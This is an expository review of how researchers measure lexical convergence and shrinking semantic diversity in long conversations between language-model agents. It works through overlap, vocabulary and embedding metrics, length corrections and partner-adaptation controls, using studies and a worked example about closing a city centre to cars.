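# Lexical convergence and loss of semantic diversity in long conversations between language models

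## What can narrow when language models talk to each other at length

A language model is a program trained on a large body of writing to continue the text it receives. When several models, which researchers call agents, exchange messages, the output of each becomes input for the next. In many experiments the agents receive nothing else, such as messages from a person, search results or new documents. Over many messages they may come to share phrases, keep returning to one subject, settle on one position or stop offering new reasons. Lexical convergence means that the agents share more wording as their conversation goes on, and loss of semantic diversity means that the range of meanings they express shrinks. Either can occur without the other, and neither by itself shows that the agents are considering fewer arguments.

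In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two models, Mistral Nemo Base 2407 and Llama 2 13B, and gave them no instructions. The first model continued a seed sentence, the second continued the first model's output, and they alternated for 50 messages of at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. One run began with a remark about train stations at night. The models moved from the atmosphere of stations to coffee shops in American cities, and then one message repeated the sentence "I like to go to the local grocery store" with the pharmacy, the post office, the library and the bank in place of the store. After reading the transcripts by hand, the researchers judged that 35 of 50 runs fell into repetition. This figure is a poor guide to current chat systems because both models were base models, which have had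 no training as conversation partners, and each received only the other's latest message.

Other experiments give the agents more to work with. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, telling one agent to support a statement and the other to oppose it. They compared self-play, in which both agents are copies of one model, with mixed-play, in which the models differ. At the long end, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three agents talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic. A turn is one agent's message, a round is one pass in which every agent may speak, and a run is one whole conversation. (Maiti and colleagues use the words differently: their "turn" is two messages and their "round" a whole conversation.)

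A long transcript takes more compute to produce and more time to read, and it is more useful only if its later messages contain new ideas. This matters most in work without a single right answer, such as proposing research or making plans. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system for such work is useful to the extent that it explores different plausible ideas, and that a system that explores few of them can inflate its users' confidence in a mediocre solution. If twenty messages restate the first two, a reader who mistakes length for thoroughness gets that false confidence.

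### Four layers and a small example

At least four aspects of a conversation can narrow. The first is wording, the words and phrases the agents use. The second is topic, or meaning more broadly, which is what their messages are about. The third is stance, which is whether an agent is for or against a position on a stated question, and how strongly. The fourth is the set of arguments, which are the reasons agents give for or against a position, each counted once however they word it.

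Suppose that agents are discussing whether a city should close its centre to cars, and that their messages contain these sentences:

1. Closing the centre to cars will cut air pollution.
2. Banning vehicles downtown would make the air cleaner.
3. Closing the centre to cars will not cut air pollution.
4. Closing the centre to cars will hurt shops.

| Pair | Words in common | Does closure cut pollution? | Argument |
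|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | "the" and "air" | Both yes | The same |
| 1 and 3 | All nine words of sentence 1 | Yes against no | Sentence 3 denies the argument of sentence 1 |
| 1 and 4 | The first six words | Sentence 4 takes no position | Sentence 4 adds a new one |

Judging variety by shared words would rank these pairs the wrong way round. Sentences 1 and 2 would look more varied, although sentence 2 adds no new reason. Sentences 1 and 4 would look repetitive, although sentence 4 adds a second argument. Sentence 3 is harder to classify because it disputes an earlier reason without offering a new one for or against the closure. The four sentences therefore contain two arguments about the closure, cleaner air and harm to shops, plus one rebuttal. Anyone who counts the rebuttal as a third argument should say so.

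Measures of form and measures of content also disagree on real data. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reports on sets of replies that crowdworkers wrote to a single question. One set included "It was pretty dull", "Very little, it was uneventful", and three other replies conveying that not much had happened. A metric that counts distinct word sequences could not distinguish sets like this from sets whose replies differed in content. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) again found low agreement between the two kinds of measure.

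Vocabulary, meaning and stance have not always narrowed together in long conversations. Kong and colleagues report that vocabulary kept growing while meaning stayed the same. Ko and Geiping recount how copies of Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, repeatedly drifted into spiritual themes with a drastically reduced vocabulary. In Ko and Geiping's own debates, the messages that Grok 4.1, a model from xAI, wrote as supporter and as opposer grew more similar in meaning, while the positions it reported in the two roles stayed different.

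*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stances and arguments in essays by five language models with those in essays people had written for debates in the New York Times. On questions with two clear sides, 56.1% of the model essays supported the proposition and 34.5% opposed it, compared with 49.7% and 43.1% of the human essays. Of the human main arguments, 65.3% had no close match within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments, taking one representative argument from each model. The stance figures pool 97 debates, so they would look just as balanced if all five models agreed with each other in every debate, as long as the side they took varied between debates. They therefore can't show whether the models kept a human range of positions. The models also wrote their essays separately, so conversation cannot have caused the lack of variety.

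### Embeddings, cosine distance and entropy

To compare meanings automatically, researchers turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Maiti and colleagues used 768 numbers for each message, and Ko and Geiping used 384. The individual numbers have no labels, but in an invented example with only two numbers, the first could rise with talk of air quality and the second with talk of traffic rules. Sentence 1 might then get (4, 3), sentence 2 (3, 4), and sentence 4, which doesn't mention the air, (0, 5).

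Each list defines an arrow, and cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results, and |a| is the length of arrow a. For sentences 1 and 2, the sum is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24. Both arrows have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. For sentences 1 and 4, the cosine is 15/25 = 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. A distance of 0 means that two arrows point the same way, and a distance of 1 means that they are at right angles. The arrows' lengths don't affect the distance, so the distance between (4, 3) and (8, 6) is 0.

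In this toy version, sentence 3 does too, because it concerns air and traffic rules exactly as much as sentence 1 does, and neither number reflects whether a sentence denies something. A real embedding can keep some trace of the word "not", but only a test can show how much.

Real distances also mean little without a comparison. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance) above 0.8. Replies from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Randomly paired replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2, so replies that score 0.8 seem nearly identical by comparison.

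Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are too easy a comparison because they share neither a subject nor a format. They instead compared replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs had similarity scores above 0.8. The replies that Jiang and colleagues had collected exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of their similarity. But a high score still partly reflects that two texts answer the same question, as agents in a debate always do.

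Embeddings suit texts, which have no natural categories. Where categories do exist, as with yes and no, Shannon entropy measures how evenly a group spreads over them:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the categories, and p is the share of the group in each. If four agents are asked whether closing the centre will cut pollution, and two answer yes and two no, H is 1 bit. A three-to-one split gives about 0.81 bits, and unanimity gives 0. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, apply this formula to agents' yes-or-no positions after every round to get the group's stance entropy.

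Raising 2 to the power H turns entropy into an effective number of categories, which is 2 for the even split, about 1.75 for three against one, and 1 for unanimity. This number depends heavily on what one counts. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 750 metaphors for time, 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. Much of that variety came from replies that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that committed to one, the effective number was 1.86.

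### Inside a message, between agents, over time and across runs

Narrowing can also happen in different places. A single message can repeat itself, as the list of local shops and offices did. Two agents can become alike, as in the converged runs of Maiti and colleagues, where each model reproduced the other's last output. One run can narrow over time, so that its fortieth message adds less than its fourth. Separate runs with the same setup can also arrive at the same few ideas, which someone who reads only one run will not notice.

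A result for one of these places may not hold for another. Chen and colleagues had groups of agents discuss a research topic and then write a proposal, with 50 independent sessions per topic in each setting. Within a session, the ideas spread further apart in meaning as the discussion went on, around a centre that moved less and less. But across sessions, the finished proposals clustered together in several settings, most of all when the agents played experts from different fields. In the city example, ten runs might each raise both clean air and harm to shops. Each run would look reasonably broad, but all ten together would still contain only two arguments.

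Showing that a conversation has made two agents more alike requires measuring the change in their similarity since the start, as well as the final level. Jiang and colleagues found similar replies from models that had never interacted with each other. Two agents whose messages resemble each other at turn 20 may therefore have been just as similar at turn 1, in which case the conversation caused no narrowing between them.

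### Agreement and lost arguments

Stance entropy falls when agents' positions converge, but it does not show how they converged. For example, four agents might all end up favouring the closure in each of two runs, giving a stance entropy of 0 both times. In the first run, they discuss the cleaner air, the doubt in sentence 3 and the harm to shops, and judge the closure worthwhile despite the drawbacks. Their agreement has some justification because they considered reasons on both sides. In the second run, no agent goes beyond sentences 1 and 2, so the harm to shops never comes up.

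Wan and colleagues study the difference between agents that agree because they have integrated the evidence and agents that agree because they have discarded it. They divided the facts of an issue among the agents and checked which ones still appeared in the messages after each of three rounds. Up to 72% of the facts that mattered for judging the issue had disappeared by the end. However, the check covers only the latest round's messages, so a fact that the agents weighed, settled and stopped repeating counts as lost, just like one they ignored.

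When a question has a right answer, one can check whether convergence did harm, and often it helped. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) separates debates in which a correct majority switched to a wrong answer from those in which a wrong majority switched to the right one. Replaying held-out debates showed that freezing all of them would have prevented 251 collapses but also 804 corrections. There is no answer key for whether a city should close its centre, so in such a debate the reasons given have to serve as the evidence.

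A transcript shows which arguments the agents raised and later dropped, but not the ones they never raised. Kim and colleagues could identify such gaps because they had human essays on the same questions. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility. Among nine human writers, one traced the obsession to 19th-century social change and advertising, one argued that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, and one wrote about religious purification. None of these appeared among the models' representative arguments when the models received only the question. When the researchers asked for essays as varied as possible, four of the five models made the historical argument, but only one made the cultural argument and only one the religious one.

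## Measuring repeated words and shrinking vocabulary

Counting words is the easiest way to check whether a conversation has narrowed, because it needs no second model and anyone can repeat it. Some counts measure lexical overlap, which is the share of words or word sequences that two messages have in common. Others measure lexical diversity, which is how varied a text's words are, regardless of their meaning. Almost all of these counts depend on length, so a conversation can appear to narrow, or to keep producing new material, when only the number of words has changed.

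### Overlap between two messages

The Jaccard overlap of two messages is the number of different words that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two messages. The result is 0 when the messages share no words and 1 when they use exactly the same words. In the example about closing a city centre to cars, sentence 1 ("Closing the centre to cars will cut air pollution") and sentence 3, which only adds "not", share nine of their ten distinct words, so their overlap is 0.90. Sentence 4, about harm to shops, shares six of eleven with sentence 1, or 0.55. Sentence 2 ("Banning vehicles downtown would make the air cleaner") shares two of fifteen, or 0.13. The contradiction therefore scores as most similar to sentence 1, and the paraphrase as least similar.

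Jaccard overlap ignores the order of words. "Cars will hurt shops" and "Shops will hurt cars" have an overlap of 1, although they make different claims. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced for evaluating machine translation, takes some account of order by counting n-grams, which are sequences of n words in a row. To compare a message C with an earlier message R, one computes:

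BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in C that also occur in R, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. A sequence counts at most as many times as R contains it, so repeating one phrase doesn't raise the score. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when C is at least as long as R, and exp(1 − r/c) when C is shorter, where r and c are the lengths of R and C in words. With sentence 3 as C and sentence 1 as R, the four shares are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7. Their product is 0.1875, and its fourth root is 0.66.

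ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both messages in the same order, with gaps allowed. For messages of m and n words:

ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

All nine words of sentence 1 occur in the same order in sentence 3, so the score is 18/19, or 0.95. For the two sentences in which cars and shops swap positions, the longest common subsequence is "will hurt", so the score is 0.5.

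| Compared with sentence 1 | Jaccard | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 3 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.95 | Denies the argument of sentence 1 |
| Sentence 4 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.71 | Adds a new one |
| Sentence 2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.24 | The same |

The BLEU scores for sentences 3 and 4 are closer together because the added "not" interrupts several of the longer sequences. The ranking is still the same in all three columns, so a more elaborate overlap score doesn't solve the problem of paraphrase and denial. Sentence 2 scores zero because it shares no two-word sequence with sentence 1, and one zero among the four shares makes their product zero. Many programs add a small number to avoid this, so BLEU scores for short messages depend partly on that choice.

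A text can also repeat many of its words while steadily adding information. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) quotes a text about the food chain written in the persona of a child: "The grass gets eaten by the bunny. The bunny gets eaten by the fox." These sentences have a Jaccard overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, but the second adds a fact.

Differences in message length limit Jaccard overlap. If one message contains 10 different words and the other 50, their overlap cannot exceed 0.2, even if every word in the short message also appears in the long one. Two agents may therefore appear to converge in wording because their messages have become more similar in length. Even when lengths are constant, only a comparison with pairs of models that never interacted can distinguish convergence from wording that both models used from the start.

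### Two base models in a loop

Overlap scores are most useful when agents repeat each other almost word for word, as the two models that Maiti and colleagues connected often did. Each of the 50 runs began with a different seed sentence, ten from each of five sources: a GPT-4 model, Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers and novels. Of these runs, 35 ended in loops, even though the models sampled with moderate randomness (a temperature of 0.7) rather than always picking the most likely next word, a well-known cause of repetition.

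Loops occurred with seeds from every source. Some began early and others only in the last few messages. Once a loop started, it usually lasted until the end of the run. Some of the 15 runs without a loop also strayed from their subject, and a few jumped abruptly to computer code, lists or numbers.

For every message, the researchers computed its distance from the message before it, which the other model had written. They used one minus the Jaccard overlap, one minus BLEU, and the cosine distance between embeddings. They also tracked changes in a coherence score, which estimates from pairs of words how well one message follows another. Their detector marks a run as converged when the distance d stays below a cutoff c for three steps in a row:

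d(t) < c, d(t+1) < c and d(t+2) < c

Requiring three consecutive distances below the cutoff keeps a single repetition from counting as a loop. The cutoff also has to be high enough to include repetition with small changes. "I like to go to the local grocery store" and "I like to go to the local pharmacy" share six of their nine distinct words, so their Jaccard distance is 0.33. With a hypothetical cutoff of 0.4, the series 0.85, 0.35, 0.80, 0.33, 0.30, 0.31 would count as convergence from the fourth value on, but the isolated 0.35 would not count.

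Maiti and colleagues chose the cutoffs and the number of steps by comparing the detector's output with runs they had labelled by hand. They give no error rate for other runs, so the detector isn't an independent check on their hand count of 35. Cosine distance gave the clearest signal, falling sharply at the start of a loop and staying low, and the Jaccard and BLEU distances followed similar paths. But wording and meaning both stop changing in a near-verbatim loop, so the experiment can't show which measure to trust when only the wording or only the meaning changes.

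The setup encouraged loops. Both models are old by current standards, and as base models they continue text, so they tend to follow a list of similar sentences with another similar sentence. The 50-token limit often cut a message off mid-sentence, and the next model completed it, which may have kept lists going. Each model received only the latest message, so once that message was all repetition, neither model had an earlier subject to return to. A chat model that receives the whole conversation can return to earlier subjects, but it also has more repeated text to copy. The experiment had no condition in which one model continued its own output, so it doesn't show that pairing two models caused the loops.

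### Variety within a text

To measure the variety of words in a text, one can divide the number of different words, or types (V), by the total number of words, or tokens (N):

type-token ratio = V / N

A token here is one occurrence of a whole word. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (Labbé, Labbé and Savoy, 2026) gives the example "I saw a man with a saw", which has seven tokens and five types, for a type-token ratio of 0.71. Counted as dictionary entries, the sentence has six different words, because the first "saw" is a form of "see" and the second is a tool. Ratios from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers defined a word in the same way. Distinct-n, a common measure in research on dialogue, divides the number of different n-grams by the total number of n-grams, so Distinct-1 is the type-token ratio.

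Word entropy also reflects how evenly a message uses its words. It is the Shannon entropy of the words in one turn, where p is each distinct word's share of the message. The nine words of sentence 1 each occur once, so its entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If an agent writes sentence 1 twice in one message, the type-token ratio falls from 1 to 0.5, but the entropy stays at 3.17 bits because each word's share is unchanged. If two agents send each other sentence 1 fifty times, both measures stay constant because no message repeats a word. Detecting that kind of repetition requires joining several messages before counting, or comparing them with an overlap score.

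Cumulative vocabulary is the number of different words that have appeared since the start of a run:

L(k) = |U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ U_k|

Each U is the set of different words in one stretch of the conversation. Kong and colleagues use stretches of ten rounds. In the example of four sentences about cars, the running total of different words is 9, 15, 16 and 18. The paraphrase adds six new words without adding an argument, while the sentence about shops makes a new argument with only two new words.

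Compression programs offer another way of detecting repetition. A program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing a string of characters with a pointer to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), which applies this method to sets of arguments, the ratio is:

compression ratio = size before compression / size after compression

The compression ratio is usually a text's original size divided by its compressed size, so a higher value means more repetition. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* instead divides compressed size by original size, so a higher value means less repetition. It reports 0.541 for human text and 0.587 for machine text, which would be about 1.85 and 1.70 under the first definition. Anyone comparing studies has to check which definition each one uses. Compression replaces only exact copies with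 pointers to earlier text, so a reworded argument takes up nearly as much space as a new one.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) finds that compression captures much the same information as slower comparisons of n-grams. It recommends reporting three figures that correlate only weakly with each other: the compression ratio, the repetition of long n-grams, and Self-BLEU, which scores each text in a set against the others using BLEU and averages the results.

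Compression can also show how much of a new stretch of conversation repeats what came before. Kong and colleagues compress the history H alone, then the history followed by the new stretch W, and divide the uncompressed size of W by the difference:

R = |W| / (C(H followed by W) − C(H))

C is the size after compression. This ratio was on average 4.1 higher late in the runs than early on. Some increase is expected, because later stretches have a longer history to copy from. But the real history saved more space than another run's history or a shuffled version of the run's own, and this advantage was larger late in the run.

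### Correcting for length

The type-token ratio falls as a text grows because common words keep coming back while new ones become rarer. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) derives the decline from Heaps' law, an empirical rule under which vocabulary grows more slowly than text:

V = α N^β, with β below 1, so V / N = α N^(β−1)

If β is 0.7, for example, doubling the length multiplies the ratio by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, even if the writer has changed nothing. The drop is much larger over long texts. *An investigation into language complexity of World-of-Warcraft game-external texts* (2015) reports a ratio of 0.09 for a collection of about 230,000 tokens. The average ratio is 0.73 when the same collection is divided into samples of 100 tokens.

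Word entropy has the opposite bias. The entropy of a message of N words cannot exceed log₂ N, which is 7.6 bits for 200 words and 5.6 bits for 50. If agents start writing shorter messages, their entropy per turn will tend to fall even if they draw on the same vocabulary.

Cumulative vocabulary can never fall, because a word that has appeared once stays in the count. Even the loop about local shops would raise it by a word or two with every new place. The curve can therefore keep rising when a conversation is adding nothing but new nouns. The rate at which new words appear is more informative, but it falls in almost any long text, so it needs a baseline.

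The simplest remedy is to compare equal amounts of text. *SPA* (2026), which compares methods of rewriting articles, leaves out texts of fewer than 100 words and cuts all others to 100 words before measuring their diversity. For a long conversation, one can compute the type-token ratio in windows of equal size and track the average. A related measure, MTLD, is the average number of words it takes for the ratio to drop below a threshold, which is 0.72 in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025).

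Windows have to be longer than the repetitions they are meant to detect. If an agent keeps giving the same 300-word speech, no 100-word window contains a repeated passage, so the average ratio does not fall.

Another remedy is to calculate how many different words a random sample of the same text would contain. Labbé and colleagues describe a formula by the linguist Charles Muller for a sample that makes up a share u of the whole:

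V(u) = V − Σ Vᵢ (1 − u)ⁱ

V is the number of types in the whole text, and Vᵢ is the number of types that occur exactly i times. A type that occurs i times is missing from the sample with a probability of about (1 − u)ⁱ, so the sum is the expected number of missing types.

Labbé and colleagues applied the formula to Donald Trump's part of the first presidential debate of 2024, in which he used 1,184 types in 8,064 tokens. Partway through, the formula overestimated how many different words he had used so far, by more than 10% in the middle. They found a similar shortfall in vocabulary in every presidential debate since 1960 and write that natural texts have one with rare exceptions. It occurs because speakers take up topics one at a time. Country names cluster where the debate turns to foreign policy, whereas a random sample would scatter them from the start. After correcting for this, the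 researchers estimated that Trump would have used 1,062 types in 6,729 tokens, the number Joe Biden spoke, compared with Biden's 1,193 types.

Kong and colleagues built a similar reference for their conversations of 1,000 rounds. They took each word's share p(w) of all the words in a run and calculated how many types one would expect after n independent draws:

E[V(n)] = Σ [1 − (1 − p(w))ⁿ]

The term (1 − p(w))ⁿ is the probability that n draws all miss the word w. The researchers set n to the number of words the agents had produced by each point.

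| | Observed | Expected from random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Word types by round 500 | 3,572 | 3,382 |
| New types per 100 tokens, rounds 1 to 200 | 4.737 | 4.545 |
| New types per 100 tokens, rounds 801 to 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.348 |

New words were still appearing by the end, but at about a seventh of their early rate. The rate expected from random draws dropped even further. Kong and colleagues conclude that random draws do not fully reproduce the continued arrival of new words.

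Part of that gap arises because their method puts each word back after drawing it, so some words come up several times and others never. The four sentences about cars contain 35 words, 18 of them different. Thirty-five draws with replacement would yield only 14.2 different words on average, so the sentences would exceed the reference by almost four words regardless of word order. Muller's formula describes draws without replacement, so it gives exactly 18 for the complete text.

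The same effect can be large in a long run. Suppose that half of all types occur once, a sixth twice, a twelfth three times, and so on, a common approximation for natural text. At the halfway point, a shuffled version of such a run would contain about 15% more types than the reference of Kong and colleagues. In the last fifth, it would add new types at about 1.9 times the reference's rate. The actual runs had 6% more types than the reference at round 500 and added new ones at twice its rate in the last 200 rounds. If their word frequencies roughly followed this distribution, the late doubling is about what a shuffle would produce, and the vocabulary at round 500 was smaller than a shuffle would give, as in the presidential debates. The vocabulary kept growing, with seven new types per 1,000 tokens even after round 800, but the comparison gives little reason to think that it grew faster than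 it would by chance.

### Earlier work on simulated villagers

*Cohesive Conversations* (Chu, Chen and Nakayama, 2024) used word counts to examine the logs of a well-known simulation in which 25 agents, all running on GPT-3.5, lived in a village for a day and held 290 conversations. The agents picked up each other's phrases over the day, although a single conversation often looked flawless. The word "collaboration", for example, spread until every agent was collaborating with someone. The more conversations an agent took part in, the more alike its conversations tended to be.

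Their figures also illustrate the problem of length. Distinct-1 was 0.117 for all conversations together, but 0.445 in a later comparison that appears to cover only the last tenth of them. That tenth should have been the least varied, because Chu and colleagues found that repetition got worse as the day went on. It seems to have scored almost four times as high mainly because it contained far fewer words.

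The researchers tried to repair the conversations by checking each new message against earlier ones and having the model rewrite it when it was repetitive, contradictory or made up. In one version of the repair, Distinct-1 for that last part fell from 0.445 to 0.292, which suggests less variety, while Distinct-3 rose from 0.886 to 0.919, which suggests more. The repaired conversations had more turns, and their messages averaged 42 words instead of 24. Longer text lowers Distinct-1 whether or not the agents repeat themselves, so its fall doesn't show that the repair failed. Counting keywords avoids some of this difficulty, because extra length tends to raise the number of conversations that contain a given word. Over the whole day, the number of conversations that mentioned collaboration fell by up to 44%.

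In a second study, reported in *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation*, Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024) restarted 20 of the conversations ten times each from the same point, this time with Llama 3, and measured variety across the ten versions. Variety declined over the simulated day, but removing the agents' memories and earlier conversations from the prompt lessened the decline. When the prompt held only the task instructions and the current conversation, Distinct-3 rose from 0.535 to 0.800, and restoring a single memory could bring it down to 0.595. A longer history thus made separate versions more alike, whereas the base models of Maiti and colleagues fell into loops with almost no history. The two results are compatible because the first concerns similarity across versions and the second concerns repetition within one conversation.

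When researchers compute Distinct-3 over all ten versions at once, it mixes repetition within each version with similarity between versions. Chu and colleagues saw this when they changed the order of the information in the prompt. In one order, the agents began to cycle through the same exchange, and the share of final messages that were duplicates rose from 7.9% to 66.5%. Distinct-3 fell to 0.191. Yet the average cosine similarity between the ten versions also fell, from 0.791 to 0.747, as if the conversations had become more diverse. Each version was repeating its own material, which exaggerated the differences between versions.

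Vocabulary could also grow without any such change in similarity. The researchers renamed two agents Harry Potter and Severus Snape after removing most of the background information from their prompts. The agents began to use words such as "potion" and "wizard", and Distinct-3 rose from 0.706 to 0.761. The average similarity between versions stayed at 0.693.

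## Separating adaptation to a partner from language the models already share

Agents may share wording because one adopted it from the other, because they are discussing the same thing, or because their training gave them the same habits. Only the first is entrainment, which is lexical convergence that comes from adapting to a particular partner. The agents renamed Harry Potter and Severus Snape, for example, could both write "wizard" because of their names, without either picking the word up from the other.

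Researchers studying people could treat a shared term as a sign that two people had talked, because people who have not talked usually choose different terms. *Lexical Entrainment for Conversational Systems* (Shi, Sen and Lipani, 2023) cites studies by Susan Brennan in which people in separate conversations had a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same object. Within a conversation, people tend to settle on one term and keep it.

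Shi and colleagues tested whether automated booking agents did the same. They used 10,438 written dialogues in which one person asked for hotels, taxis or restaurants and another played the booking agent. A noun phrase counts as established once both speakers have used it, and the degree of entrainment is the average number of established phrases in a speaker's messages:

ENTR = (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ) / n

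E₁ is the number of established phrases in the speaker's first message, and n is the number of messages. The human agents averaged 0.80, while four dialogue systems from 2019 to 2021 averaged between 0.56 and 0.72. When one user asked for a "confirmation number", the human agent gave one, but all four systems gave a "reference number", which was the more frequent term in their training data or templates.

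This example is informative because the user's term differed from the one the systems habitually use. If the user had asked for a "reference number", the same replies would have counted as entrainment, although the systems would have given them to any user. In another dialogue, a user asks for "the reference number for that reservation", and the agent replies with "your reference number". Shi and colleagues interpret this as the agent adapting to the user, but the agent had already used the term nine messages earlier. The score also tends to rise over a dialogue, partly because the list of established phrases can only grow.

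### Pairs of speakers who never met

To estimate how much overlap would occur without contact, researchers build artificial pairs. They combine one speaker's messages with those of a speaker from a different conversation on the same subject. These two speakers share the subject and any common habits, but they cannot have adapted to each other. The gap between real and artificial pairs is therefore a better estimate of adaptation than the overlap itself:

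gap(t) = overlap in real pairs at round t − overlap in artificial pairs at round t

Adaptation takes time, so this gap should be close to zero at the start and then grow. Three invented results show how to read it:

| Real pairs, first and last round | Artificial pairs, first and last round | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, then 0.40 | 0.20, then 0.20 | Partners adapted to each other |
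| 0.40, then 0.40 | 0.40, then 0.40 | Shared subject or shared habits |
| 0.20, then 0.40 | 0.20, then 0.40 | All conversations drift the same way, for example into mutual thanks |

The control is weaker when conversations can change subject freely. Suppose two pairs of agents are discussing the car-free city centre, and one pair turns to delivery vans while the other turns to cycle lanes. The partners in the first pair share the word "van" because they are both talking about vans, but an artificial pair made from the two conversations does not. Some of the gap in shared words between real and artificial pairs then comes from the difference in subject. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by having every pair describe the same objects.

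### A guessing game with abstract shapes

In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared people and GPT-5 agents in a game with tangrams, which are abstract shapes without fixed names. Both players see a board of 20 shapes, but only the informant sees which one is the target. The informant describes it, and the guesser has to find it. A correct guess earns a point and swaps the roles. A wrong guess loses two points and prolongs the round, which is the whole exchange about one target. People usually start with long descriptions and settle on short labels, such as "the batman".

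The human data came from an existing collection of spoken games by 42 pairs, with 3,288 rounds. The researchers had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play in writing, for 905 rounds, with access to all their earlier messages and images. Since the agents could not click on a shape, each shape had a two-letter tag that they were not allowed to mention to each other. All 45 sessions ended early because an agent broke this rule. They lasted 20 rounds on average, compared with 78 for the human pairs.

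To build artificial pairs, the researchers matched rounds in which different pairs had described the same target, no more than two rounds apart in their sessions. Where possible, they also matched the number of turns and whether the guess was correct. Both speakers in an artificial pair therefore had experience describing the target, but not with each other.

A program then listed the expressions that both players in a pair had used, leaving out function words and very common words. It grouped close variants, such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape". The main measure is the share of turns that contain at least one expression from the pair's list.

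| | People | GPT-5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 42 | 45 |
| Artificial pairs | 21, with 204 rounds | 20, with 238 rounds |
| Turns with a shared expression, real pairs | About one in five | 97.9% |
| Turns with a shared expression, artificial pairs | Few | 98.2% |
| Odds ratio, real against artificial (95% interval) | 6.85 (6.51 to 7.20) | 1.26 (0.99 to 1.61) |
| Trend in real pairs over 30 rounds | From about 10% to over 30% | Flat, at 95% to 100% |
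| Trend in artificial pairs over 30 rounds | Mostly flat, near zero | Flat, at 95% to 100% |

An odds ratio compares odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. If one in five turns contains a shared expression, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing by 6.85 gives odds of 0.036, or about 3.5% of turns. For the agents, the interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference between real and artificial partners.

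These results are also compatible with some adaptation, because the measure had almost no room to rise. Shared expressions already appeared in 98.2% of turns, and multiplying the odds by 1.61 would raise that figure to only 98.9%. The agents' turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, so nearly every turn contained something that the partner also wrote at some point. One agent described a shape as a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", and an agent from another pair could easily use several of the same words. When the researchers measured how often shared expressions occurred, rather than whether a turn contained any, real agent pairs scored modestly higher than artificial ones in the middle rounds.

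Description length has no such ceiling, and people shortened their descriptions much more than the agents did. Between the first and second time a shape was the target, people's descriptions fell from an average of 29.0 words to 15.3, while the agents' fell only from 71.7 to 69.1, so the agents did not develop short labels. Neither group's instructions rewarded brevity. Wang and colleagues tested only one model in the full game, so other models might behave differently.

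The human odds ratio of 6.85 may overstate the effect of shared history. A pair's list of shared expressions can grow with every round, and a longer list makes any given turn more likely to contain one of them. Real human pairs averaged 78 rounds, and artificial pairs fewer than 10. The artificial human pairs also matched shapes only by outline, so the two speakers might be describing shapes of different colours. The agents all saw boards from the same human session, and their artificial pairs matched the exact piece. However, people's shorter descriptions don't depend on either choice, so there is little doubt that people adapted to their partners.

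Late in their sessions, human pairs used only about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, yet 99.8% of all their rounds ended in a correct guess. A short label, "the batman", had replaced a much longer description. Someone who measured only the pairs' words would find a shrinking vocabulary and rising overlap, and might wrongly conclude that the conversation had become poorer.

### Agents that start with different styles

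Copies of one model with the same instructions write alike from the start, so they have little room to converge. Kandra, Demberg and Koller avoided this problem in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) by giving 17 copies of GPT-4o different styles of speaking. Each copy talked with every other copy about what makes a day good. The researchers excluded 12 conversations that ended in repetition, which left 124.

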